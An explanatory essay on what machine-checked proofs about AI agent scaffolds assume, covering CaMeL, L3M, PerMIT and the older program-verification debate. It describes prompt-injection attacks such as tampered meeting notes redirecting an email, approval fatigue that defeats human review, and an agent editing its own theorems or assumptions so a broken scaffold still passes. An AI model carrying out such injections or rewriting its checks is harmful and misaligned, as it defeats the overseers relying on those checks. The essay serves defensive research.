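# What Proofs About AI Agent Scaffolds Assume: Tools, Environments and Human Approvals

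## What a proof about an agent scaffold says and what it takes for granted

An AI agent is a language model combined with a program that can take actions such as reading files, querying a database, sending an email or running a command. The model is a trained neural network that can only take in text and return text. The program, called the scaffold, turns some of the model's output into actions, returns the results to the model and enforces any limits its developers have set. Many engineers call it a "harness" instead, and *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), which examines how changes to these programs affect coding agents, uses both words for the same thing.

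A scaffold is conventional software, which computer scientists have long been able to prove things about. Researchers have begun to publish scaffolds with machine-checked proofs, as in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026). A proof that an agent cannot take some harmful action, whatever the model writes, is useful because it holds for a bad model as well as a good one. But every such proof starts from assumptions: tools work as described, the call that runs is the one the scaffold checked, the environment matches the proof's model of it, and people examine what they approve. The value of the proofs depends on how often all of these assumptions hold.

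### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) prints the full loop of a research prototype called Ark, which takes only 18 lines of code. Each pass begins with the context, which is the text the model will read. It contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's task, and a record of what has happened so far. The scaffold sends the context to the model, which returns text.

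The scaffold then parses the text for a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. If it finds none, it treats the text as the final answer and stops. If it finds one, it checks the call against its rules, then allows it, refuses it, or asks a person to decide. According to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), coding agents usually ask the user before they touch files outside the working directory or run a command that isn't on a list of permitted ones. The scaffold executes the call only after this check, by passing it to the tool. It then adds the tool's output to the record, so the next pass starts with a longer context. A single turn of OpenAI's coding agent can include hundreds of tool calls, according to the company's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*.

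An agent changes the outside world only when its scaffold executes a tool call. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) therefore concludes that the scaffold is the natural place for limits. The model reads the user's instructions and untrusted files in one stream of text, so the scaffold should treat each tool call as an untrusted request and check it against permissions stored outside the conversation.

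### Why the model may output anything

It would be simpler to prove that the model behaves well, but *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) shows that a verifier who can only run an agent must try every possible context before declaring it safe. The proof compares an agent that is harmless in every context with a second that behaves identically except in one context, where it does damage. A verifier who runs both will see no difference until they try that context.

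Proofs about scaffolds avoid the problem by assuming nothing about the model. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, represent the model as a procedure with no body. Dafny, the programming language and proof checker they use, is given only the procedure's return type, which specifies the kinds of action that exist and the arguments each can take. It must then prove that the safety policy holds for every value of that type. Programmers call this "havoc". Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, takes the same approach but calls the model an adversarial oracle.

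The proof is by induction. Moon and Varshney express a policy as a condition $\Pi(s, a, e, s')$, where $s$ is the state before a step, $a$ is the action the model proposes, $e$ is the event the scaffold emits in response, and $s'$ is the state afterwards. A refused action counts as an event with no effect. They first show that the starting state is safe, then that any action $a$ taken from a safe state leads to a permitted event and another safe state. It follows that no sequence of actions, whatever its length, produces a forbidden event. They do this for a simplified description of the scaffold, then prove that each step of a more detailed description matches a step of the simplified one, so the safety result holds for the detailed description too.

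Such a result does not depend on how the model was trained or how capable it is, so developers can switch to a newer model and keep the proof. The result also holds when the model follows malicious instructions planted in a web page, because the induction covers every output those instructions could cause. But according to *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, scaffold code changes much faster than developers retrain models, and a proof about the old code may not hold for the new version.

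Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, illustrates what the worst-case view adds to testing, using an online store's returns assistant with seven tools and eleven rules. Shashank calls a rule "enforced" if it holds for every call the model could propose, and "delegated" if it holds only as long as the model follows it. With a plain loop and no guard, every rule was delegated, and the solver's first counterexample was a $406 refund in the first turn. A guarded scaffold of 91 lines enforced eight of the nine rules that Shashank could check; the ninth was part of a contradiction in the store's own instructions. Shashank then planted eight one-line bugs in the guard, six of which had no visible effect while the model followed the rules. When three Claude models played the assistant in 18 runs, the guard never had to block a proposal, so a tester would learn little about bugs of this kind from watching such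 runs.

This generality has drawbacks. The security blogger joe-b-security, in *Can Formal Methods Apply to Agent Security?*, points out that a worst-case model may yield attack sequences that no real language model would produce, and that these are hard to tell apart from real design flaws. The method also covers only properties that can be expressed in terms of actions and states. Moon and Varshney place truthfulness and manipulation outside its scope. They also warn that the proof gives hardly any protection to a scaffold whose tools include a general-purpose command line, because a single permitted action can then do almost anything. Finally, the proofs show only that something bad never happens, so a scaffold that refused every call would pass.

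### What a correct program relies on

Software engineers worked out the relation between a correct program and a good result in the 1990s. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates the machine, which the engineers build, from the environment in which they install it. What the customer wants, the requirement $R$, is a condition on the environment. What the programmers get, the specification $S$, covers only the events and states that machine and environment share. A third description, $E$, records what is true of the environment whatever the machine does. The engineers' task is to make sure that

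$$E, S \vdash R$$

or in words, that the requirement follows logically from the environment's properties together with the specification.

Jackson's example is a lift. The passenger wants the car to stop at the floor, but the control software can only switch a motor and read a sensor. The sensor comes on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor. The software then switches off the motor, and the car rises another 8 inches, stopping a quarter of an inch below the floor. If the brake wears and the car coasts for 12 inches instead, it stops almost four inches above the floor, even though the software still meets its specification.

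Jackson insists that the turnstile sign $\vdash$ means deduction, so $R$ has to follow from $E$ and $S$ with no further knowledge of the environment. Anything else the argument needs must be written into $E$, where someone can dispute it. In the same year, Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson built this into a general framework in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering". Zave later summed up the paper's view of requirements by writing that the environment "is not the most important thing--it is the only thing". *Terminology*, a set of University of Waterloo course notes, takes its definitions from the paper. It defines a requirement as a property the customer desires, a domain assumption as a relevant property that the environment has without the machine or in spite of it, and a specification as a property that programmers can implement directly and that supports the requirement.

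In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde uses the term "expectations" for assumptions about people, whom no machine can compel. The essay also describes a correct derivation from a false premise. An Airbus A320 had a serious incident while landing at Warsaw on a rainy day, and the cause may have been a premise in the design of the braking logic that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving along the runway. That premise is false when a plane aquaplanes, because the plane moves while its wheels do not turn.

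### The four assumptions

For an agent, the machine is the scaffold. The environment is everything else: the tools, the systems behind them, the people who answer approval requests, and the model. A proof about the scaffold assumes nothing about the model, so Jackson's formula becomes

$$\text{for every model output } m:\quad A_{\text{tool}},\ A_{\text{call}},\ A_{\text{env}},\ A_{\text{appr}},\ S \ \vdash\ G(m)$$

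Here $m$ stands for everything the model writes during a run, $S$ is the scaffold's specification, and $G$ is the guarantee. Jackson's single $E$ has split into four:

- $A_{\text{tool}}$, the tool assumption: each external tool does what its description or specification says, and nothing more.
- $A_{\text{call}}$, the call assumption: the tool call that the scaffold checked means the same to the component that executes it.
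- $A_{\text{env}}$, the environment assumption: the model of the surroundings in the proof allows for everything the real surroundings can do.
- $A_{\text{appr}}$, the approval assumption: a person's "yes" shows that the person understood the action and wanted it.

Published proofs divide up their assumptions differently but cover much of the same ground. Moon and Varshney assume "effect exclusivity", which means the agent can affect the outside world only through the verified interface. Metere assumes the scaffold can intercept every tool call before it reaches a real service. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) bases its safety theorem on a hypothesis called Structured Intent Fidelity, which says that executing an action mirrors the verified logic and has no side effects that the proof left out. This hypothesis covers much of what is assumed about tools and calls. Writing a condition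 into the theorem as an explicit hypothesis makes it a named assumption, which readers can see and test. None of these three assumptions concerns a person's consent, so any guarantee that includes the words "without approval" also needs an assumption about consent.

### The database example

An engineer asks an agent to remove old test databases. The agent has two tools. One lists the databases, each labeled "test" or "production", and the other deletes a database by name. Production databases serve real customers. The scaffold stores the labels from the listing and a record of which deletions a person has approved. When the model asks to delete a database labeled "test", the scaffold passes the call on. If the label is "production", the scaffold shows the request to a person and passes the call on only after the person approves deleting that database. It rejects names that are not in the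 listing.

This fits a form that Jackson prescribes for specifications, "whenever c is true do not permit e to occur", where c is a condition the machine can evaluate from what it has already observed and e is an event it controls. Here c is "the label is production and there is no yes on record", and e is the delete call. The proof needs to cover only three branches, and it holds for every text the model could produce. Together with the four assumptions, it guarantees that the agent never deletes a production database without a person's approval.

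Each assumption can bring this down alone, with the other three true:

- Tool: the delete tool's description promises to remove one database, but the tool also removes every other database on the same server, and one of those is in production.
- Call: the scaffold takes the name "orders" to mean the copy on the test server, and the component that runs the call takes it to mean the original on the production server.
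- Environment: after the listing, a colleague connects the live website to a database with the label "test", a change that the proof's model leaves out, and the agent deletes it as a leftover.
- Approval: a person who has said yes to thirty requests in a row says yes to the next one without reading it, and it names the customer database.

In all four cases, the scaffold does what its specification requires and the proof is valid. The proof shows that no production database is deleted without approval if certain assumptions are true, but in each case one of those assumptions is false.

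### The trusted base

The four assumptions depend on the proof's trusted base, which is the code, hardware, services and people that the proof assumes are correct. Moon and Varshney list the safety policy, the definitions that link the simplified description to the detailed one, the boundary between modelled events and real effects, Dafny and its compiler, and a small piece of code that delivers the model's actions to the scaffold. They do not list the model, its prompts or its training. *Right to History* (2026), which describes a system for recording what agents do, has a different trusted base: the processor, the storage and the system's own core code. It leaves machine-checked verification of that code to future work.

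*SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), includes the model's weights and system prompt in the trusted base, even though it also calls the model an untrusted code generator. That makes sense for agents in general, where a corrupted model can do real harm. A scaffold proof mainly serves to remove the model from the trusted base. For the database agent, the base then consists of the scaffold's proof checker, the two tools, the database server, whoever maintains the labels, and the person who clicks "yes".

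### False assumptions, wrong proofs and omitted harms

Moon and Varshney trace failures in a deployed system to three sources, which need different repairs. One is a false assumption, as in the four cases above. That has to be repaired in the world, by fixing the tool, refreshing the labels or changing how people approve things.

A proof is wrong if the scaffold itself fails even though every assumption about its surroundings is true. For example, the scaffold might keep a person's approval for one database and apply it to the next. No sound proof could show that the running code avoids this fault, and a proof checker would normally reject any attempt. The fault can still get through if the checker has a bug or if the proof is about a description that the code doesn't match, a gap that joe-b-security stresses. Errors can also occur where proven code meets unproven code. *Zero-Trust Formal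 Methods* (2026), an account of AI agents that built proof-checking software, reports a checker that passed verification even though the part that printed its results could still print the wrong verdict.

Even when the assumptions are true and the proof is sound, an agent can do damage that the guarantee doesn't cover. The database agent, for example, might delete a test database that held the only copy of a month's experimental results. According to *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, specifications are the most important thing its system still trusts, and no tool can check whether they are adequate. Moon and Varshney had language models write some of their specifications. In one case the model left a field empty, and the safety condition was about that field. The condition was then true of everything, and the specification passed every automatic check. Similarly, the rule "every deletion on record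 has an approval" would be true of a scaffold that recorded no deletions. Shashank lists a related trap, in which an assumption rules out behaviour of the thing being verified. Anyone who assumed that the scaffold never passes on an unapproved deletion could prove the guarantee in one line, but the proof wouldn't show whether the scaffold actually blocks such deletions.

Whether a loss counts as an omitted harm or the result of a false assumption depends partly on how the guarantee is worded. If the guarantee covers databases "with the label production", then losing the database that a colleague had just connected to the website is an omitted harm. If it covers databases "that serve customers", the same loss results from a false assumption about the environment. The second wording fits Jackson's rule better, since the rule says that requirements describe the environment. It is also more useful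 because the theorem then includes the assumption that the label is up to date, which an engineer can check.

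## The case for proofs with named assumptions

People who build verified scaffolds acknowledge that their proofs rest on assumptions, but argue that a proof leaves an operator with better assumptions than testing does. An operator who relies on testing has to trust the model to behave well in every context that might arise, and no test suite covers them all. A proof reduces what the operator has to trust to a short list of statements about tools, files, servers and people, so anyone can read the list and challenge its weakest entry.

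The list is also complete in one useful sense. If a guarantee follows logically from the assumptions and the scaffold meets its specification, then any run that breaks the guarantee must have broken an assumption too:

$$\neg G(m) \;\Rightarrow\; \neg A_{\text{tool}} \lor \neg A_{\text{call}} \lor \neg A_{\text{env}} \lor \neg A_{\text{appr}}$$

After an accident, investigators therefore have four places to look, and the model isn't one of them.

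### The precedent in cryptography

Cryptography went through a similar change. Early designers argued informally that a scheme was hard to break, and people used it until somebody broke it. Cryptographers now first define security, usually as a game with exact rules about what the attacker may see and what counts as winning. They then prove a reduction, a procedure that turns any attacker who wins the game into a program that solves some mathematical problem, such as factoring very large numbers. Nobody has proved that factoring is infeasible, but the reduction replaces the question of whether any attack could work with a single problem that many people study. If that problem turns out to be easy, cryptographers can tell which schemes no longer have a valid security proof.

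A scaffold proof works the same way. The attacker chooses everything the model writes and wins if a forbidden action happens, and the proof shows that the attacker can win only if an assumption is false. Cryptographers also build large protocols out of parts and prove that the whole is secure if each part meets its own definition. Scaffold builders would like to do the same with file tools, network tools and approval screens.

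The comparison with cryptography is weaker in two places. First, many products rely on the same few hardness assumptions, so experts have good reason to spend years attacking those assumptions. The assumption that a delete tool removes one database and nothing else concerns one tool at one company, and the next release may make it false. Second, cryptographers can define exactly what it means to read a message without the key, but nobody has a comparable definition of a harmless action, so scaffold proofs deal only with harms that someone has described in terms of tool calls.

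### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

Much of this work builds on CaMeL or is compared with it, although CaMeL came without a formal proof. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in the 2025 Google DeepMind paper "Defeating Prompt Injections by Design". A prompt injection is text from an outside source, such as an email, that the model follows as if the user had written it.

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the design, which extends Willison's 2023 proposal to use two language models. A privileged model reads the user's request and plans the tool calls. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but cannot call tools, and the privileged model receives only a reference to its output. This protects what *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) terms control flow integrity, meaning that only the privileged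 model decides which calls run, in what order and under what conditions.

An attacker can still change the data the plan uses. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes replaces the address with their own. The quarantined model extracts that address, the plan runs exactly as written, and the attacker receives the document.

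CaMeL closes this gap by having the privileged model write its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, which a custom interpreter runs. The interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may read it, and a value computed from others inherits their tags. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, an ordinary Python function that checks the tags and allows or denies the call. Bob's address came from untrusted notes, so the policy can block the email or ask the user.

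Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledged that CaMeL relies on users to write the policies and keep them up to date, and that people who face constant approval requests may start approving everything. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) add in *CaMeLoT* that CaMeL's threat model trusts the user's prompt, the system prompt and the output of some tools. CaMeL therefore needs both a tool assumption and an approval assumption, though neither appears in a theorem.

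*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) still listed a machine-checked proof of noninterference as future work. Noninterference means that changing the untrusted input cannot change any value tagged as trusted. *The LLMbda Calculus* models CaMeL's defence and proves that the model has this property. For example, if the policy requires an email's subject and body to be trusted, injected text cannot alter either one in any email that passes the check, although it may still influence who receives it.

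A precise property also makes faults easier to recognise. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports Garby and colleagues' observation that CaMeL's actual interpreter can miss influence that passes through a condition, so a value may keep its trusted tag even though untrusted data helped determine it. Under a definition of noninterference this is a bug, whereas without the definition one could argue about whether it matters.

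Nikolaou and colleagues also extend CaMeL, by checking the whole plan before any tool runs. They translate the plan into a finite-state machine and search every path for violations of rules such as "isolating a computer from the network requires approval". If the search finds a violation, the privileged model receives that path and tries to repair the plan. The translation lets loops repeat any number of times, which may rule out some safe plans but does not make the search miss dangerous ones.

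### L3M: permission as something a program must hold

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon, takes the approach furthest. It describes a scaffold written in Lean 4, a programming language that is also a proof checker. The scaffold's theorems are about checks in the code that runs, and a change that breaks a proved property stops the program from compiling.

They assume that an attacker controls some of the text the model reads and can use it to make the model do whatever the attacker wants. What the model can then do depends on its grant, which records the directories and Git branches it may use, the network hosts it may reach, and whether it may start other agents. (Git is a program that stores successive versions of files.) A human writes the first grant, and agents pass on parts of their own grants to the child agents they start.

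The grant takes effect in several steps:

1. At startup, L3M creates a capability token for each permission in the grant and none for the rest. A token is a value that carries its own scope. The network token, for instance, contains the list of permitted hosts.
2. L3M sorts operations that touch the outside world into effect classes, such as reading files or using the network. Each operation takes a token as an argument, so a tool without the token cannot even express the call.
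3. The model sees only the tools whose effect classes its tokens cover. A forbidden tool is simply absent.
4. Code that Eisenach and colleagues call a provider makes the real system call, after comparing the request with the token's scope once more. At this point L3M also refuses file paths that lead out of the permitted directory through a symbolic link, which is a file that redirects to another location.

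The scheme would fail if a tool could make its own token, so only the module that defines a token type can construct one. An automatic check in every build looks for code that gets around this restriction. The check also rejects code that writes files or starts processes directly, unless that code is in one of a few listed modules. The web-fetching tool's type includes only the network class, so a reader can tell from one line that the tool cannot access files.

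Agents can write new tools in Lean under the same rules. Each program declares the effect classes it uses, Lean's type checker rejects any undeclared use, and at run time the program receives only tokens that the agent already holds. For example, an agent that repeatedly reads files one by one to collect unfinished tasks can turn that procedure into a tool, which will have no more access than the agent already had.

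### One theorem, symbol by symbol

The claim that a child agent never gets more than its parent rests on a short theorem:

```
theorem grant_restrict_le (parent role : Grant) :
  (parent.restrict role).le parent = true
```

The keyword `theorem` introduces a statement that Lean accepts only with a proof, and `grant_restrict_le` is its name. In the brackets, `parent` and `role` stand for any two values of type `Grant`. `parent` is the parent's permissions, and `role` is the permissions that the child's role calls for. The statement after the last colon must hold for every such pair. The expression `parent.restrict role` computes the child's grant by keeping, for each kind of permission, only what both grants allow. `le`, short for "less than or equal to", compares that result with `parent` and returns true or false, and `= true` states that it returns true.

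If the role calls for a shell (a general-purpose command line) but the parent doesn't have one, the computed grant doesn't include one either. If an agent tries to start a child with wider permissions, L3M rejects the request instead of trimming it.

A sceptical reader still has to look up `le`. If it were defined to return true for every pair of grants, the theorem would hold but guarantee nothing. But reading one definition is far less work than reading every program that agents will write.

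Exact statements matter here because a descendant's grant can exceed the one stored for the first agent in the tree. Eisenach and colleagues prove this with a counterexample in which a first-generation child receives access to its parent's own Git branches, which the parent's stored grant doesn't list. Their theorem about the whole tree therefore adds those branches to the bound. It stops applying once a human changes the grants by hand.

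### What the theorems rest on

L3M grades each of its main guarantees by what the proof uses. Software computes the grade from the proof, so an author cannot declare it. "Kernel" in the table means the small core of Lean that checks proofs.

| Guarantee | The proof rests on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A file tool cannot name a path that climbs out of the agent's directories | Kernel | Covers the text of the path; symbolic links need the check at run time |
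| A child's grant never exceeds its parent's when it starts, and no agent grants itself permissions | Kernel | Later changes by a human |
| Startup creates tokens only for permissions in the grant | Kernel | The build prevents forged tokens; no theorem does |
| A tree of agents cannot spend more than its root's budget | Kernel | Covers one batch of loans from parent to children |
| An admitted agent-written program uses only admitted building blocks | Kernel | Covers those the program names directly; Lean's processing of source code and the providers need trust |
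| Under the default settings, a tool whose effects nobody can undo and no token limits always goes to review | Kernel | The reviewer's judgement |
| L3M can restore a file it edited to its earlier bytes | Kernel and a named assumption about Git | Git eventually deletes old copies |

The last row shows how a named assumption works. Before an edit, L3M saves the old contents in Git's object store, which files data under a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the data itself. To undo the edit, L3M asks Git for the data with that fingerprint. No proof in Lean can establish that the copy of Git on a particular computer will return the right bytes. Eisenach and colleagues therefore write this down as a proposition about the world, together with the observations that would falsify it, and the theorem takes the proposition as a hypothesis. In simplified form, for any file contents $b$:

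$$A_{\text{git}} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{restore}(\text{save}(b)) = b$$

Anyone using the conclusion has to supply $A_{\text{git}}$, so the assumption can't be omitted unnoticed. A single read that returned different bytes would refute the assumption. L3M treats two other dependencies the same way. It assumes that Git's reset command returns a branch to its earlier state and that the software running containers (isolated environments for programs) enforces the plan it receives.

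Eisenach and colleagues also give a bound on leaks that shows how much an assumption can carry. Suppose one agent can read a company's private source code but has no network, while another can search the web but has no access to the code. They communicate only by mail. Let $S$ be the source code, $M$ the private agent's mail, $E$ everything the web agent sends out, and $Z$ the public information. If the mail always fills exactly $k$ bytes, then

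$$I(S; E \mid Z) \;\le\; I(S; M \mid Z) \;\le\; H(M \mid Z) \;\le\; 8k \text{ bits.}$$

$I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and $H$ is the most information a message can carry on average. The first inequality holds if the mail is the only route to the web agent, because what the agent sends then cannot contain more information about the code than the mail it received. If the timing or number of letters can vary, or the agents share a file, the bound fails unless $M$ includes those channels. L3M's grants do not prove that no other route exists, and L3M does not yet enforce a limit of this kind.

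### What L3M does not claim

No theorem covers a whole L3M session. Each one concerns an individual check, and Eisenach and colleagues argue informally that the checks together confine the agent. They do not claim that the model's code is correct or that the model had a good reason for a permitted action. An agent allowed to read a secret key and publish a file can copy the key into that file. The confinement argument does not cover information leaks through side channels such as timing, or shells without a sandbox, which only a special permission called "wild" allows. L3M also lets a human give one agent both the private source code and access to any host on the internet.

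Six of the seven rows in the table rest on the kernel alone, which makes them look stronger than they are in practice. The theorem about paths helps only if the file provider and the file system also work correctly, and the theorem about tokens depends on the build's checks. These dependencies belong to L3M's trusted base, which includes Lean's compiler, six small C files, the Linux kernel, Git, the model provider's interface, and the human who writes the first grant and answers review requests. Eisenach and colleagues list these in prose, but most are not hypotheses of any theorem, so in the strict sense L3M names only a few of its assumptions.

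The restrictions also make an agent somewhat less useful. Eisenach and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, with three attempts at each. Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code, solved 59.5% of tasks within three attempts with its permission checks off. L3M solved 41.7% with a shell and without review, and 27.0% when every tool was either undoable or limited by a token. Eisenach and colleagues say L3M trails Claude Code because of a lack of tuning. The fall from 41.7% to 27.0% better measures the effect of giving up the shell, since the scaffold was otherwise the same, but 37 tasks are too few for a precise estimate.

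### How other designs state their trust

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different risk, that the company hosting an agent might swap the model or forge its output. The VET system attaches evidence to each output so that an outsider can check that it came from the declared agent. Its "component integrity" assumption is that every external service on the agent's list behaves according to its specified interface, and faulty services are out of scope. This one sentence covers every data feed and model provider. If a trading agent uses a price feed, VET's evidence can show which price the feed sent, but the only reason to believe the price was right is the assumption. The assumption is easy to find and dispute, but it gives a tester much less to work with than a statement about the bytes Git returns, because someone still has to spell out what each service's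 interface specifies.

The trusted base in *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) explicitly includes the human operator whenever that person accepts an approval. It also includes the Python interpreter, the storage system, the operating system and any administrator with direct access to the database. Zhang limits what a careless approval can do. An operation needs approval from a policy or a person, but it also needs a valid capability, enough budget and a place within the current task's limits, so approval cannot make up for a missing permission. Zhang supports this with tests rather than machine-checked proofs, and found no unauthorised effect in 119 cases.

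The most careful accounting comes from Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PerMIT*, a design for protecting what an agent remembers between sessions. Text from outside stays hidden from the main model until a person or another model confirms the exact text at a gate. Jiang and colleagues prove two properties in Lean. Action Integrity means that every argument reaching a sensitive tool is something the user typed, or something the user approved, byte for byte, for that tool. Reasoning Integrity compares two runs, $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, that have the same starting point, user input and random choices but different hidden text:

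$$DT(\rho_1) = DT(\rho_2) \;\Rightarrow\; Beh(\rho_1) = Beh(\rho_2)$$

Here $DT$ is the record of everything the gate displayed and every decision made there, and $Beh$ is what the agent did. Hidden text can influence the agent only by changing $DT$.

The appendix lists thirteen assumptions, with what each one supports and where it is weak. Assumption A4 is that when a user accepts a value, they intend exactly that value for that tool. Jiang and colleagues consider it weakest when people approve items in batches, and they note that a language model acting as the reviewer may violate it. Action Integrity depends on A4 but Reasoning Integrity does not. Because the assumption is named, a reader who doubts that people look at what they approve can tell which theorem to discount.

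PerMIT also has gaps. An approval covers a value and a tool but not a purpose, so the agent can reuse the value later in a different task. The Lean proofs are about a model of the memory interface, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs do not show that a deployed scaffold matches that model. They provide the Lean files only on request, which makes it harder for outsiders to look for flaws in these proofs than in L3M's, whose code is open source.

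### Looking for assumptions nobody wrote down

Eisenach and colleagues could name their assumption about Git because they knew they depended on it. In hazard analysis, analysts start from possible harms and work back to look for dependencies that designers have missed. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers use for aircraft and self-driving cars. STPA focuses on harm caused by interactions between parts, even when each part works.

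Their example is a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleague, giving the reason in the subject line. Nobody attacked the agent, and every tool worked correctly.

An analyst using STPA begins by asking what each affected person values, including people affected indirectly, such as the other attendees. Each value implies a possible loss. For example, the user values privacy, so disclosing private information is a loss. Next the analyst works out which system behaviour could cause the loss and whether it is serious enough to justify a requirement. Doshi and colleagues arrive at two requirements: notifications must leave out private information unless the user authorises it, and attendees must be told promptly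 about every change.

A scaffold can't enforce these as they stand, so Doshi and colleagues restate them in terms of tool calls. No email may contain data that is private to its recipient, and each change to an event must lead directly to one email to every attendee. They put the tools and rules into Alloy, a program that searches all possible sequences of steps up to a chosen size. Alloy soon found private data going out in an email when the rules were left out. It found no violation once they were added, and the agent could still reschedule events and notify people.

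The rules can protect the appointment's title only if something marks it as private, so this result rests on an explicit assumption about the tool, that the title's label is correct. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which tools describe themselves to agents, makes such labels optional and advises treating tools as untrusted. Doshi and colleagues propose requiring labels for confidentiality, trust and capabilities. They expect that a company can trust the labels on its own tools. For tools from an open market, they suggest that companies use only trusted vendors or require certification of the labels first, and they think it may eventually be possible to check some labels against a tool's code.

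For the agent that deletes old test databases, an analyst would start from the loss of customers' records and work back to a possible cause, a live database still labeled "test". A proof that assumes the labels are correct would not reveal that cause.

STPA relies on the analyst's imagination and has no test for completeness, whereas David Dalrymple and colleagues propose including a formal model of the surrounding world in the proof. Doshi and colleagues give a small worked example but do not measure how many hazards their method finds or misses in real agents.

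### Does naming an assumption help?

Naming an assumption does not make it true. If a disk is corrupt, Git may fail to return the right bytes, whatever L3M's theorem assumes. Someone who sees "machine-checked" on a product may also pay less attention to the assumptions than they would without the proof.

Defenders of named assumptions can grant that a named assumption may fail. An unwritten assumption fails just as easily, and people are less prepared for it. Once $A_{\text{git}}$ is explicit, a tester can store a million files and read them back, and a program can recompute the fingerprint after each read to catch a mismatch. If the assumption fails, engineers know that the undo theorem no longer applies and that the theorem about child agents' grants is unaffected.

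This reply is strong for Git, whose behaviour is narrow and easy to observe. It is weaker for VET's component integrity, which testers have to check service by service and again after every update. It is weakest for PerMIT's A4. Naming that assumption makes it as visible as the other two, but it is harder to test because no log records what a person meant by clicking "accept".

It is also tempting to make a failing proof pass by assuming more. Eisenach and colleagues raise this danger for agents that improve their own scaffold, since a change that breaks a theorem will not compile unless the agent also rewrites the theorem. They recommend that someone other than the agent hold the specification and judge each new version, including the assumptions its proofs use. Named assumptions make that job easier because a reviewer can compare the old list with the new one and ask why an assumption was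 added.

So far, builders have put more work into stating assumptions than into trying to break them. L3M's evaluation measures how many tasks agents solve and what review costs, but not how often Git or the container software violates the assumption made about it. Jiang and colleagues came closer by testing language models as reviewers at PerMIT's gate on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in an agent's memory for later use. No attacks succeeded, whether the reviewer was the agent's own model or a smaller one. This result covers only automated reviewers on one benchmark and doesn't establish whether a person's acceptance satisfies A4.

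## The case that the main risk lies outside the proof

A sceptic can agree that a named assumption is better than a hidden one and still think that scaffold proofs achieve little. If most accidents come from mistaken beliefs about the scaffold's surroundings, or from harms that nobody thought to forbid, a proof about the scaffold removes only a small part of the danger. The arguments for this view are decades older than language models and originally concerned conventional software, including missile-warning systems.

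### The moonrise of 1960

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large force of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who assessed the report doubted it, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had picked up its own signals reflected from the rising moon. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, argues that a proof that the warning program was correct would not have prevented the alarm.

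Designers start from a model, a simplified picture of the part of the world that matters to them, and write both the program and the specification in terms of it. A proof of correctness shows that the program satisfies the specification. If the model leaves out the moon, so does the specification, and the proof still succeeds. Smith therefore wants computer scientists to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency", since the proof compares two formal descriptions with each other, not with the world.

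Smith's paper conflates several complaints that support different conclusions. One is about computers as physical things, another is about models, and a third is about what people want.

### A proof concerns a mathematical object

The philosopher James Fetzer made the complaint about physical computers in its purest form. Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Deduction gives certainty only about abstract objects, such as algorithms.
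2. A running program is a physical process, and people know how physical things behave only from experience.
3. So no deduction can guarantee what a running program will do.

Fetzer concluded that verification as a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility".

*Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), a furious letter to the journal from ten computer scientists, calls Fetzer's article an attack on a straw man, arguing that nobody in the field promises an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer replied that the target was C. A. R. Hoare, a founder of the field, who had written that all the consequences of executing a program can in principle be deduced from its text. Fetzer also denied having called verification useless, and said the point was that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it guarantees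 performance.

Put that way, the two sides hardly disagree. Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, traces the quarrel to the Fallacy of Identification, his name for confusing a mathematical model with the thing it models. A theorem about the model is certain, but it applies to the machine only as well as the model fits the machine. The same holds for all applied mathematics, including predicting a satellite's orbit. In a letter Barwise reports, Bevier and two co-authors add that the fit is very close for computers, since a physical logic gate behaves almost exactly like its mathematical counterpart. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, connects Fetzer's doubt to a much older doubt about whether past experience gives anyone a reason to expect the sun to rise tomorrow.

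The mathematician Richard Dudley later complained that Barwise had misquoted Hoare, who wrote that deduction reveals the consequences of running a program "in any given environment". Barwise answered that this does not settle the dispute, because "environment" can mean either the physical surroundings or a mathematical description of them, and Hoare's sentence is plausible only for the description.

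Fetzer's claim also fails if taken literally. As Ladkin (2019), in the mailing-list post *Fetzer*, points out, a specification that is true of everything has a one-step proof for any program on any machine. That is a debater's point, but an earlier essay has a more useful reply. Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, suggests writing the doubt into the specification. If $P$ is what the program should achieve and $H$ means that the hardware works, engineers can prove

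$$Q = \neg H \lor P$$

or in words, either the hardware has failed or $P$ holds. This is the same as $H \Rightarrow P$, the form that L3M's theorem about Git takes. If $P$ turns out false while $Q$ has been proved, the owner should call a hardware engineer and leave the programmers alone.

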